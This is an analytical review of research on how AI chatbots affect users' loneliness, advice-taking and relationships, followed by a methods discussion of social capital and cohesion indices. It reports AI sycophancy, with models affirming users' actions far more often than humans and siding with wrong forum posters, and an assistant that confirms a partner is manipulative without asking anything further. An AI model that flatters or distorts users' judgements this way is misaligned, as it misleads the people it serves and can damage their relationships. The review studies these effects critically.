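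These experiments measured what people intended to do, a few minutes after a conversation. They did not track whether participants apologised or whether the two people were still speaking a month later, and a half-point drop in willingness may end few friendships. The live experiment also did not establish who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to repair. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so it is unclear whether either version was better than no conversation.

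Sycophancy like this was common at the time of the tests. Across 11 leading models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51% of Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

### Advice that people follow

Following a chatbot's advice takes more effort than pressing a thumbs-up button, but it may not show that the conversation helped. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK population. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group had a casual conversation. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it. The figure was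 60% when the problem was severe and the stakes were high, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But the people who had received advice were doing no better than the control group.

The 75% may overstate the advice's influence. Someone who already planned to see a doctor will truthfully report having followed advice to see one. The control group had no advice to follow, so it provides no comparable rate for people who would have acted anyway.

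*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares people's ratings of their advisers with the decisions they made afterwards. Participants decided about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and stated their opinions more often. However, donations did not differ between the groups, so the chatbots' higher ratings for being convincing were not matched by a greater effect on decisions.

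People don't accept whatever a chatbot recommends. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. Obedience to bad advice therefore can't alone explain why the UK trial showed no benefit. Good advice may take more than three weeks to help, particularly if it concerns a career, and a follow-up after a year would have been more likely to detect a slow benefit. Good advice may also solve a problem too small to affect a person's overall well-being, such as an awkward relationship with a colleague. Asking whether that particular problem had improved would have been more likely to detect this kind of benefit.

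### Two weeks without AI

A user can rate a chatbot's answer but not the conversation with another person that it replaced. If she asks ChatGPT for a recipe, she may be happy with it, but the company's data won't show that she would otherwise have called her mother.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses by paying 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants. A random half stopped for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

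Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also reported more social support (by 0.10) and more frequent meetings in person (by 0.18). In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people, and this gap widened over time. Their working hours didn't change detectably.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered again. The difference in loneliness was now 0.16. The fourteen-day group also felt more competent and more in charge of their own lives. Neither of these last two differences had been detectable at the end of the fourteen days, so a company that stopped measuring then would have missed them.

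Participants' accounts support the idea that AI had been displacing contact with other people. In 7.7% of the answers about how their social lives had changed, members of the fourteen-day group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. In another 9.2%, they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, so part of the effect may come from spending less time on devices in general.

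The participants knew which group they were in, so those offered an $80 bonus to give up AI could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Asking the control group to give it up for a day should have reduced this problem. In addition, 26% of the control group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed the people most attached to it.

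### Trials that gave people a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives.

The researchers also asked participants how much their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships, with 4 as the neutral answer. One of their scores ignored direction, so answers of 2 and 6 both counted as an impact of 2. In the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger impacts, and people who wanted company more saw it as more humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano see this as a possible concern. But a large impact on this score can be positive, and a person's belief that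 a chatbot changed their relationships is weaker evidence than a change in the relationships themselves.

A trial of Flourish, an app built to improve well-being, had better results. Its chatbot asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave the app to a random half of 486 students at three American colleges for six weeks and put the other half on a waiting list. By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings. They also did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly, but most of the students weren't clinically unwell at the start, which left little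 room for improvement.

Approval and outcomes agreed in this trial. Students used the app on an average of 3.5 days a week, though the researchers had asked for only two, and 58% mentioned better well-being when asked what using it had been like. But the results call for caution, partly because two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares in it. Students on a waiting list also know they are missing something meant to help, whereas the word-game players in the Replika trial at least had a task of their own. Finally, the researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and a standard correction for that would leave none of the trends over time statistically significant, although the difference in positive feelings at week six is more solid.

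OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a larger trial than either of these, in which the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied what people talked about and whether ChatGPT used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The trial can show whether an engaging voice makes people lonelier than text does, but because everyone used ChatGPT, it can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

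A similar experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users and tracked their preferences at each setting over 20 sessions. Zhao and colleagues cite it as one of the longer studies that found little evidence of changes in psychological well-being. This suggests that a developer can learn within weeks which level of warmth users like best, but not much about whether that level is good for them.

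### How small an effect the trials could detect

Several of these trials found no difference in some outcome, and the meaning of that depends on how many people took part. With *n* people in each of two equal groups, a trial has about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, in standard deviations, when

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the number of people who entered each trial, as if they had been split into two equal groups with no dropouts.

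| Trial | People | Detectable effect | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | 0.12 | No gain in well-being |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | 800 | 0.20 | Less willingness to repair a conflict |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 0.22 | Loneliness lower by 0.10 without AI |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 0.25 | Positive feelings higher by 0.33 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 0.41 | No difference in loneliness |

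Zhao and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly, which removes much of the noise from lasting differences between them, so they could detect a smaller effect than the formula gives. Their published figures imply that the smallest detectable effect was about 0.13. An effect of 0.10 is still below that, and estimates that barely reach statistical significance tend to be too large, so the true effect on loneliness may be smaller.

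Sample size at least partly explains why the deactivation trial found an effect on loneliness and the Replika trial didn't. The Replika trial could easily have missed an effect four times larger than 0.10. The choice of outcome doesn't explain the different results, because both trials used versions of the same loneliness questionnaire, with items such as "I am no longer close to anyone".

The deactivation trial's null results are similarly weak evidence of no effect. At the follow-up, broader well-being was 0.07 standard deviations higher in the fourteen-day group, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Giving up AI might have had no effect on broader well-being, or it might have improved it by as much as it reduced loneliness.

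Even the trial of personal advice, the largest of the five, would probably miss effects that matter to a company with millions of users. On a life-satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point, roughly twelve times the 0.02-point gain that was worth £130 million by the Treasury's method. The trial's results make it unlikely that a single conversation greatly improves people's lives, but they provide little evidence about the small average gains that a company might hope for.

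### Users who say they are doing well

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, surveyed 2,192 of its users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction and about people's capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. According to Anews, about 70% said in March that their lives were going well or very well. Users' well-being was almost unrelated to how much time they spent with Claude, how many conversations they had or how long they had been users. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* adds that even the heaviest 1% of users showed no signs of lower well-being.

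A survey of this size could detect a correlation as small as 0.06, so a strong link between hours of use and well-being is unlikely among these users. But if people with interesting jobs use Claude more and are also happier, that could hide a harmful effect of using it. The records also covered only Claude, so someone counted as a light user may have spent hours a day with ChatGPT.

Anthropic put more emphasis on how people used AI. Those who said they used it intentionally, or felt in control of their use, had higher well-being, and those who felt resigned to it had lower well-being. Participants rated both their AI use and their own well-being in the same study, and a contented person is likely to rate both favourably. This correlation would therefore probably appear even if intentional use had no effect on well-being, though it may have one.

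Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists the limits that Anthropic acknowledged in its study. The study was observational and had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. Participants were paid volunteers, with heavy users and paying subscribers overrepresented. The company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Only 28% completed the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. If some of them had cut down because Claude wasn't helping them, the follow-up underrepresented users who didn't benefit.

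Diario TI also points out that Anthropic sells the product it studied and that nobody outside the company reviewed the work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that long hours are harmless, but it also reported less convenient results. Between the two surveys, respondents' confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Changes in Claude use didn't explain the fall, and many young people start a course or a job in September, which may have unsettled them.

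Interviews suggest that the capabilities score might not detect a lost skill. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) reports that of 535 people who discussed their skills, 80% named one they had improved or newly learned, and 15% named one that had got worse, rising to 25% in the youngest group. Yet according to HuffPost Greece, people who had lost a skill didn't rate their capabilities any lower. The researchers suspect that many now count what they can do with AI's help as their own ability. Someone who can no longer write code unaided may therefore give the same score as before, as long as the assistant is available.

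People may find it just as hard to notice contact they have lost. Only 4% of Anthropic's participants said that AI replaced some human contact, but when Zhao and colleagues took AI away, people who had used it mostly for practical tasks began seeing other people more. The studies covered different products and people, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, asking users whether a chatbot has replaced human contact probably underestimates how often it does, because people can't easily count the conversations they didn't have.

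Users can also approve of conversations that seem to harm them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's researchers examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", meaning exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, judgements that aren't their own or actions that conflict with their values. In one example, someone having relationship problems asks whether their partner is manipulative, and the assistant says yes without asking anything further.

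Such conversations were rare. dpa-AFX's *Daily Use Of AI May Raise Emotional And Psychological Concerns, Study Finds* (2026) estimates that distortion of reality occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 and distorted decision-making in about one in 6,000, which would be roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in the sample. Many users gave positive feedback on them. One would expect this if people can't tell that a confident verdict on their partner is wrong when they read it. But the researchers judged only the potential for harm and did not follow up with the users, so some of the partners may really have been manipulative.

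### Heavy use and long use

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether heavy use is bad for people. In the MIT trial, according to OpenAI, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in all 50 states and, according to dpa-AFX, found a link between daily use and depressive symptoms, especially among younger and middle-aged adults. Anthropic found no link with hours of use. None of these researchers randomly assigned how much each person used AI, and lonely or depressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

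Some of the disagreement comes from differences between products. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, often for company, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, which a company would normally take as a sign of satisfaction. But early intensity had no detectable direct link with well-being a year later, and a slight negative indirect link (−0.03) through continued heavy use.

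Heavy users at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the deactivation trial. But the researchers measured later use, contact and well-being in the same survey, so some people may have become unhappy first, then withdrawn from others and talked to a chatbot instead. Almost two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the follow-up.

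Differences between products can't explain everything, because the people in the deactivation trial used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks and still became less lonely without it. The benefit didn't depend on how much time they had spent on AI each day, but all of them had used it for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial provides no evidence about very light users. People who had had their accounts longer benefited more from stopping, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines.

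Anthropic, by contrast, found that people's well-being was unrelated to how long they had used Claude. Both results could be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Suppose that long-standing users score 20 on a loneliness scale with AI and would score 18 without it, while new users score 20 either way. A survey would find the two groups equally lonely, but an experiment that took AI away from a random half of each group would show that AI had made the long-standing users lonelier.

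If a company limited daily chatbot use as a safeguard, it would restrict someone who spends three hours working on a spreadsheet with a chatbot, but not someone who spends ten minutes a day asking it the questions she used to ask her sister. The company would learn more by asking both users, every few months, how many people they had talked to the day before than by tracking their time.

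## Social capital and social cohesion: definitions and indices

A woman who starts asking a chatbot the questions she used to ask her sister may feel no worse, but the sisters now talk less and may come to rely on each other less. Social scientists study shared ties like theirs using two concepts. Social capital is the networks, norms and trust that let people act together, and social cohesion is how well a group holds together. Most measures of either were designed to compare towns or countries, without AI products in mind.

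### Social capital

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in *The Forms of Capital* (1986), defined social capital as the resources a person can draw on through a lasting network of acquaintances. A lawyer whose school friends now run companies has a lot of it. James Coleman, in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), defined it by what it does, as any feature of relations between people that makes some action easier. One of his examples was New York's wholesale diamond merchants, who let each other take away bags of stones to inspect without insurance. They could do this because they belonged to a close community in which a cheat would lose his family and friends as well as his business.

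The political scientist Robert Putnam applied the idea of social capital to whole regions and countries. In *Bowling Alone* (2000) he described it as networks and the habits of reciprocity and trustworthiness that arise from them, and documented its decline in the United States.

An AI system could do well on one of these definitions and badly on another. If an assistant helps its users get jobs through people they know, it increases the users' social capital in Bourdieu's sense. But if equally good applicants without connections would otherwise have gotten those jobs, the town as a whole has gained nothing.

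Putnam also popularised a distinction between bonding ties, which connect people who are alike, and bridging ties, which connect people across differences of class, religion or ethnicity. A sister might lend someone the rent, while an acquaintance from another part of town is more likely to know of a job they haven't heard about. The Helen Clark Foundation's *Social Cohesion in New Zealand 2026* (2026) found that contact with people from different backgrounds consistently predicted stronger belonging and more accepting attitudes. Accepting people may also seek out such contact, so a survey can't show how much of the link is due to the contact itself.

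### Social cohesion

Researchers agree less about cohesion. Prandini and Villani (2025), in *Cohesion and Social Capital*, observe that almost every paper on the subject begins or ends by saying that there is no accepted definition. The most useful one for measurement comes from Chan, To and Chan, who define cohesion by people's attitudes, such as trust, belonging and willingness to help, together with the behaviour that expresses them. They separate horizontal relations between people from vertical relations between people and institutions. Prandini and Villani reproduce a later version of the scheme:

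| | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Trust in people, social support | Frequency of contact, taking part in groups |
| Vertical | Trust in institutions, their legitimacy, belonging | Political participation |

Schiefer and van der Noll reviewed the literature in *The Essentials of Social Cohesion* and found more overlap between definitions than critics had assumed. They settled on three dimensions: social relations, identification with a place, and orientation towards the common good. They left out shared values, inequality and quality of life, which they regard as causes or consequences of cohesion.

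The OECD's definition of a cohesive society, which Jenson (2019) quotes in *Social Cohesion*, includes working for the well-being of all members and fighting exclusion. Under that definition, a country that raises unemployment benefits may automatically become more cohesive, so a measure based on it cannot show whether higher benefits bring people together.

According to Prandini and Villani, most scholars of cohesion treat social capital as one part of it, while scholars of social capital tend to treat the two as separate. The clearest difference is who can have them. A person or a faction can have social capital, but the Bertelsmann Foundation's *Social Cohesion* (2012) reports a consensus that cohesion belongs only to a group or society. For example, a gang of smugglers who trust each other completely has a lot of social capital, but it probably makes its city less cohesive.

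Cohesion also differs from agreement and can coexist with conflict. Members of a choir may vote for different parties and still drive each other to hospital. A town whose residents argue for months about a planned mosque, vote on it and accept the result is more cohesive than one where nobody argues because Muslim and non-Muslim residents never speak to each other. The Bertelsmann Foundation's review notes that researchers increasingly count constructive ways of handling conflict and diversity as part of cohesion, and that questioning the social order is a legitimate part of life in a pluralist society.

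### The trust question

The most widely used measure of social capital is a single survey question about whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". In the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 round, more than 70% of people in Denmark and Norway chose the trusting answer, compared with fewer than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In the United States, the General Social Survey recorded a fall from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and the Pew Research Center found 34% again in 2023–24.

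The question is cheap to ask and has a long history. But it covers only one cell in the table above, so many researchers prefer an index that combines several questions.

### The Scanlon index

Australia has one of the longest-running indices. The Scanlon Foundation first surveyed Australians in 2007 and has done so every year since 2009. O'Donnell, Falkiner and Szachna (2025), in *Mapping Social Cohesion 2025*, describe its five domains:

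- belonging, meaning pride and a sense of belonging in Australia and in one's neighbourhood
- worth, meaning emotional and material well-being
- social inclusion and justice, meaning perceived economic fairness and trust in government
- participation in politics and community groups
- acceptance and rejection, meaning attitudes to diversity and experience of discrimination.

*Mapping Social Cohesion 2026* (O'Donnell, Falkiner and Prentice, 2026) surveyed just over 10,000 adults and put its social cohesion index at 78, compared with a baseline of 100 in 2007. The index has been 78 every year since 2023. However, 7 of the 22 points lost since 2007 come from a change of method. In 2018 the survey moved from the telephone to a mostly online panel, and people are more willing to admit that they are unhappy, isolated or less accepting of diversity when they don't have to speak to an interviewer.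 The researchers ran both versions that year, and the index was 90 by telephone and 82 on the panel.

The total can also stay steady while particular attitudes change a lot. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Australians who agreed that multiculturalism had been good for the country fell from 89% to 76%, and the share who agreed that immigrants improve society fell from 85% to 70%. In 2026, 62% thought cohesion had declined over the previous three or four years. ANU's *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (2026) reports that trust in other people was at its lowest this decade in a separate poll that June. The Scanlon domains include trust in government but don't list trust in other people, so the index could easily miss such a fall.

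Trust in government is a difficult measure of vertical cohesion because much of what looks like a change in cohesion depends on whose party is in office. In 2021, 72% of people who voted for the Liberal and National parties trusted the federal government most of the time or almost always, compared with 31% of Labor voters. Labor won power in 2022, and by 2025 trust had fallen to 29% among Liberal and National voters and risen to 58% among Labor voters.

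The belonging domain may also partly record political opinion. O'Donnell and colleagues found in 2025 that younger adults who thought the income gap was too large were 40% less likely to feel a great sense of belonging in Australia than older people who disagreed. Some of these younger adults may be critical of their country without being cut off from it.

### Three other approaches

The Bertelsmann Foundation's Social Cohesion Radar, first published in 2013, compared 34 countries on nine dimensions. Three concern social relations (networks, trust in people and acceptance of diversity), three concern connectedness (identification, trust in institutions and perceived fairness), and three concern the common good (solidarity, respect for rules and participation). Denmark came first. The radar shows each dimension as well as the total, so readers can see whether a country with a good overall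 score is weak on any dimension.

Republican staff of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee built an index mostly from administrative records and existing surveys. *The Geography of Social Capital in America* (2018) ranked Utah first among the states and Louisiana last. The county version of the index combines family unity, community health, institutional health and collective efficacy. Family unity includes the share of births to unmarried mothers, institutional health includes voting and returning census forms, and the violent crime rate is a proxy for collective efficacy. A county where more couples marry therefore scores higher even if neighbours are no closer, and many people would dispute that such a county has more social capital.

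Raj Chetty and co-authors avoided surveys altogether. For *Social capital I* (2022), they analysed the friendships of 72 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. They estimated each person's socioeconomic status and calculated, for people below the median, how many of their friends were above it:

$$\text{economic connectedness} = \frac{\text{share of friends with above-median status}}{0.5}$$

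An economic connectedness score of 1 would mean that poorer people had as many richer friends as they would if friendships ignored status. The actual share of richer friends was 38.8%, which gives a score of 0.78. Across counties, economic connectedness was strongly correlated with how far children from poor families rose up the income ladder. Volunteering rates and how closely knit people's circles of friends were had much weaker correlations with children's upward mobility. The study doesn't prove that having richer friends causes the higher incomes, but a company that wants to help poor children has more reason to look at bridging ties than at a general index of cohesion.

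### Weighing two towns

Anyone who combines several questions into one index has to decide how much weight to give each. In a hypothetical comparison of a valley town and a port, the figures are the percentages of residents who give a favourable answer.

| | Valley town | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Has neighbours to ask for help | 90 | 60 |
| Feels they belong in the town | 85 | 60 |
| Takes part in a local group | 70 | 55 |
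| Would welcome newcomers | 25 | 80 |
| Average with equal weights | 67.5 | 63.8 |

With equal weights, the valley town scores as more cohesive, but three of the four questions concern ties within the town and only the last concerns openness to others. A researcher who thinks bonding and bridging matter equally could give half the weight to the first three questions together and half to the last. The valley town would then score 53.3 and the port 69.2.

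Even a small change is enough. If *w* is the weight on welcoming newcomers and the other questions share the rest equally, the port comes out ahead whenever

$$w > \frac{81.7 - 58.3}{(81.7 - 58.3) + (80 - 25)} \approx 0.30$$

where 81.7 and 58.3 are the towns' averages on the first three questions. Equal weighting sets *w* at 0.25, so moving five percentage points of weight to the last question reverses the order.

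A researcher could also keep equal weights but multiply the four scores and take the fourth root, so that a very low score lowers the overall score more. This gives the valley town 60.5 and the port 63.1.

Statistical methods don't settle how much weight each indicator should get. The Joint Economic Committee's staff used principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to indicators that rise and fall together, regardless of how much each one matters. If towns with helpful neighbours also tend to have busy clubs and a strong sense of belonging, the method would give those three questions more weight and probably put the valley town first.

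In *Feeling Left Behind?*, Iacus, Porro and colleagues (2026) used a language model's classification of a few billion tweets to score more than 1,200 European regions on belonging, trust, being trusted and approval of government. They averaged the four scores with equal weights to get a composite measure of cohesion. Surprisingly, poor and badly connected regions had the highest cohesion of the types they compared. People there may be closer to one another, or the people who tweet may differ from their neighbours. The researchers say their scores describe the users they observed, not the population. They report well-being and ill-being separately from cohesion because opposite movements could cancel out in a single total.

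### Trusting answers and trusting behaviour

*Measuring Trust* (2000), by Edward Glaeser and co-authors, tested the trust question against how Harvard students behaved in a two-person game. One student received $15 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers doubled whatever the student sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Students who had said that most people can be trusted didn't send noticeably more, but they returned more when they were the partner. The question seemed to measure trustworthiness better than trust. Whether students had trusted people in the past, for example by lending them possessions, was a better predictor of sending money.

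Sending money is an imperfect test of trust too, because it also depends on generosity and willingness to take a risk. *Understanding Trust* (Sapienza, Toldrà-Simats and Zingales, 2013) found that the survey question mainly measures what people expect of others, which is only one reason to send the money.

People may also have different groups in mind when they hear "most people". *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) examined this using World Values Survey questions that separate trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances from trust in strangers and people of other religions and nationalities. In 41 of 51 countries, answers to the general question were more closely tied to trust in the second group, which is what the question is supposed to measure. But "most people" covered a wider circle in rich countries and a much narrower one in Confucian countries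 such as China. Correcting for this changed some countries' rankings considerably.

*Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), by Alain Cohn and co-authors, is the largest behavioural test and used lost wallets. Assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at hotels, banks, museums and other public places in 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. Each wallet was transparent and held business cards with the owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held the equivalent of about $13. For wallets without money, the rate ranged from 14% in China to 76% in Switzerland.

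*What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?* (2022), by the same team, compared these rates with survey answers and found that people returned many more wallets in countries where the answers were more trusting. This is good evidence that the question tracks a real difference between countries. But the wallet test has its own cultural bias. When Yang and colleagues repeated it in China in 2023, many employees who never sent an email had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect.

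Even if survey answers about trust correlate with honest behaviour across countries, that doesn't guarantee that the two will move together when one product changes. An assistant could persuade its users that most people are honest without making anyone more honest. Users would benefit if they had been too suspicious, but if they had been right to be careful, some would lose money to fraud. A rise in trust is welcome only if the people being trusted deserve it, so a company that records one should also check how often its users get cheated.

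### A close-knit town

Suppose a neighbourhood app in the valley town starts promoting posts that warn about newcomers. Residents organise patrols, get to know each other and feel prouder of the town. Each of the first three scores rises by 4 points, while willingness to welcome newcomers falls by 10. With equal weights, the town's index rises from 67.5 to 68. The newcomers' own answers would hardly affect the index. If 300 of the town's 10,000 residents are newcomers and none of them feels at home, the belonging score could still be as high as 97.

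*Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) used records from 229 German towns between the wars and found that people joined the Nazi Party faster where there were more clubs and associations per head. Even choirs and animal breeders' clubs helped the party recruit. The link was absent in states with more stable governments, which suggests that the effect of dense social ties depends on political conditions.

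It is reasonable to include acceptance of diversity in the definition of cohesion, as the Bertelsmann and Scanlon measures do, so that a town hostile to outsiders doesn't count as cohesive. But the weight on acceptance then becomes a moral judgement about how much hostility to excuse in a close-knit town. A company can avoid hiding that judgement by setting a separate guardrail for acceptance, so that stronger ties among neighbours can't make up for a fall in it. It should also report newcomers' answers separately.

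### Using the measures on an AI system

Most of these measures come out far too late to be used for training a system or deciding whether to launch it. The Scanlon index is published once a year, and a company may replace its model several times between editions. The radar and the congressional index appear even less often. Iacus and colleagues' underlying data has monthly scores, but it ends in 2023, and a company that trained on such scores would be rewarding its system for what people post.

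Imprecision is just as serious a problem. The 2025 Scanlon survey had more than 8,000 respondents, and its national percentages have a margin of error of one or two points. If a fifth of adults used a new AI assistant, and it raised the share of its users who trust other people by one percentage point, the national figure would rise by 0.2 points. Detecting that change reliably would take two surveys of almost a million people each, assuming about half the population gives the trusting answer.

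Even a survey that large couldn't show that the assistant caused the change. Scores on the Scanlon index rose from 84 in 2019 to a peak of 92 in November 2020, during the pandemic, which is a bigger shift than a product launch could produce. Wars, rents and elections also affect the answers, and comparing regions would help little because they all have access to much the same software. In 2025, O'Donnell and colleagues found that social media use, one suspected technological cause, didn't appear to help explain why younger Australians feel less national pride and belonging.

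Random assignment can avoid this problem for the parts of cohesion that individuals can report. A company could reliably detect a one-point difference in answers to the trust question with two random groups of about 39,000 users each. Effects on contact may be easier to detect. Ruan and colleagues cite a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people assigned to a more sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their face-to-face interactions.

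Economic connectedness comes closest to meeting the demands of timing and precision, because a social media platform already holds the data and could recalculate the figure every day. The platform can also influence the figure through the friends it suggests. But the platform could also raise it by prompting people to accept friend requests from strangers they will never speak to. Asking a sample of users whether they had met or helped their new friends would expose some of this.

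All these tests compare users of one version of a product with users of another. If the woman's assistant starts suggesting that she ring her sister, the sister may benefit as much as the woman does, but she will be in neither group unless she uses the same assistant.

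## Cohesion as a property of groups: what individual measures miss

If a company also surveyed the sister, it would learn how satisfied she is with her life, but not whether the two women can rely on each other, because that depends on both of them. Offices and towns also have features that no single member has.

### Four kinds of group property

In 1961 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Herbert Menzel distinguished properties that researchers calculate from facts about each member, properties that depend on relations between members, and properties of the group as a whole. If the calculated ones are split into averages and spreads, there are four kinds:

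- An average combines people's separate answers, such as a mean trust of 6 out of 10.
- The spread shows how far the answers differ, and between whom. A town where everyone answers 6 has the same average as one where half the people answer 2 and half answer 10.
- The pattern of ties shows who knows, helps or avoids whom. Each tie belongs to a pair of people.
- A property of the whole has no counterpart in any one resident. A town may have a shared newspaper, or an accepted way of settling disputes over land.

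National indices of cohesion consist mostly of averages, and so do the results of A/B tests.

### Two towns with the same averages

Suppose that two towns, Alder and Birch, each have 500 Catholic and 500 Protestant residents. Every resident has ten close ties within the town.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction | 7 | 7 |
| Average trust | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of trust | 2 | 2 |
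| Average trust among Catholics | 6.2 | 7 |
| Average trust among Protestants | 5.8 | 5 |
| Ties in total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ties between Catholics and Protestants | 2,000 | 100 |

Each town has 1,000 people with ten ties each, which makes 5,000 ties because each tie joins two people. In Alder, 40% of ties cross between the communities, compared with 2% in Birch. About half would cross if people chose their friends without regard to religion. Birch's 100 cross-community ties can involve at most 200 people, so at least 800 residents have no tie to the other community.

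The share of the variation in trust that lies between the communities is the variance of the community averages divided by the total variance, which is 2², or 4, in both towns:

$$\text{Alder: } \frac{0.2^2}{4} = 1\% \qquad\qquad \text{Birch: } \frac{1^2}{4} = 25\%$$

A researcher who reported only average satisfaction, average trust, the overall spread and the number of friends per person would find no difference between the towns. The researcher would need to know each respondent's religion to find the 25%, and their friends' religions as well to find the 2%.

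Data on who knows whom can show a division that answers about trust do not. If trust in Birch shifted until both communities averaged 6, the share of variation between them would fall to zero, but Catholics and Protestants might still never meet. They could all be trusting people who think only of their own community when they answer.

Ashutosh Varshney's *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002) suggests that ties across communities help prevent riots. He compared three pairs of Indian cities with similar proportions of Hindus and Muslims. In each pair, one city had a history of riots and the other was mostly peaceful. The peaceful cities had more associations, such as business groups and unions, that brought Hindus and Muslims together. But riots also drive communities apart, so the violence may have caused some of this difference.

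### The ecological fallacy and its reverse

Group figures can be misleading when used to draw conclusions about individuals. W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but immigrants themselves were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate (+0.12). The state correlation was negative because immigrants had settled in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

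The ecological fallacy is inferring the behaviour of individuals from figures for their groups. Even if trust is lower in places where more people use chatbots, chatbot users may be as trusting as their neighbours. Large cities, for example, might have both more chatbot users and less trust.

The reverse mistake, sometimes called the atomistic fallacy, is to assume that what holds for individuals will hold for the group. An applicant whose AI assistant improves her cover letters may get more interviews than her rivals. If every applicant has an assistant, employers still have the same number of jobs to fill, and the average applicant may gain nothing. An AI company is more likely to make this mistake than the one Robinson identified, since most of its data is about individual users.

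### Measuring places

Researchers can treat residents as informants about a place, and not only as people with lives of their own to report. Stephen Raudenbush and Robert Sampson called the study of such measurements "ecometrics" in a 1999 paper. Psychometrics tests how well a questionnaire measures a person, and ecometrics tests how well a set of answers or observations measures a neighbourhood. When two neighbours disagree about how satisfied they are with their lives, both may be right. When they disagree about whether people on their street help each other, the disagreement counts mostly as error, and averaging over more neighbours reduces it:

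$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of residents questioned in each neighbourhood, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between neighbourhoods. If *ρ* is one sixth, a single resident's answer has a reliability of only 0.17, but the average of 20 residents' answers has a reliability of 0.80, and the average of 50 has a reliability of 0.91.

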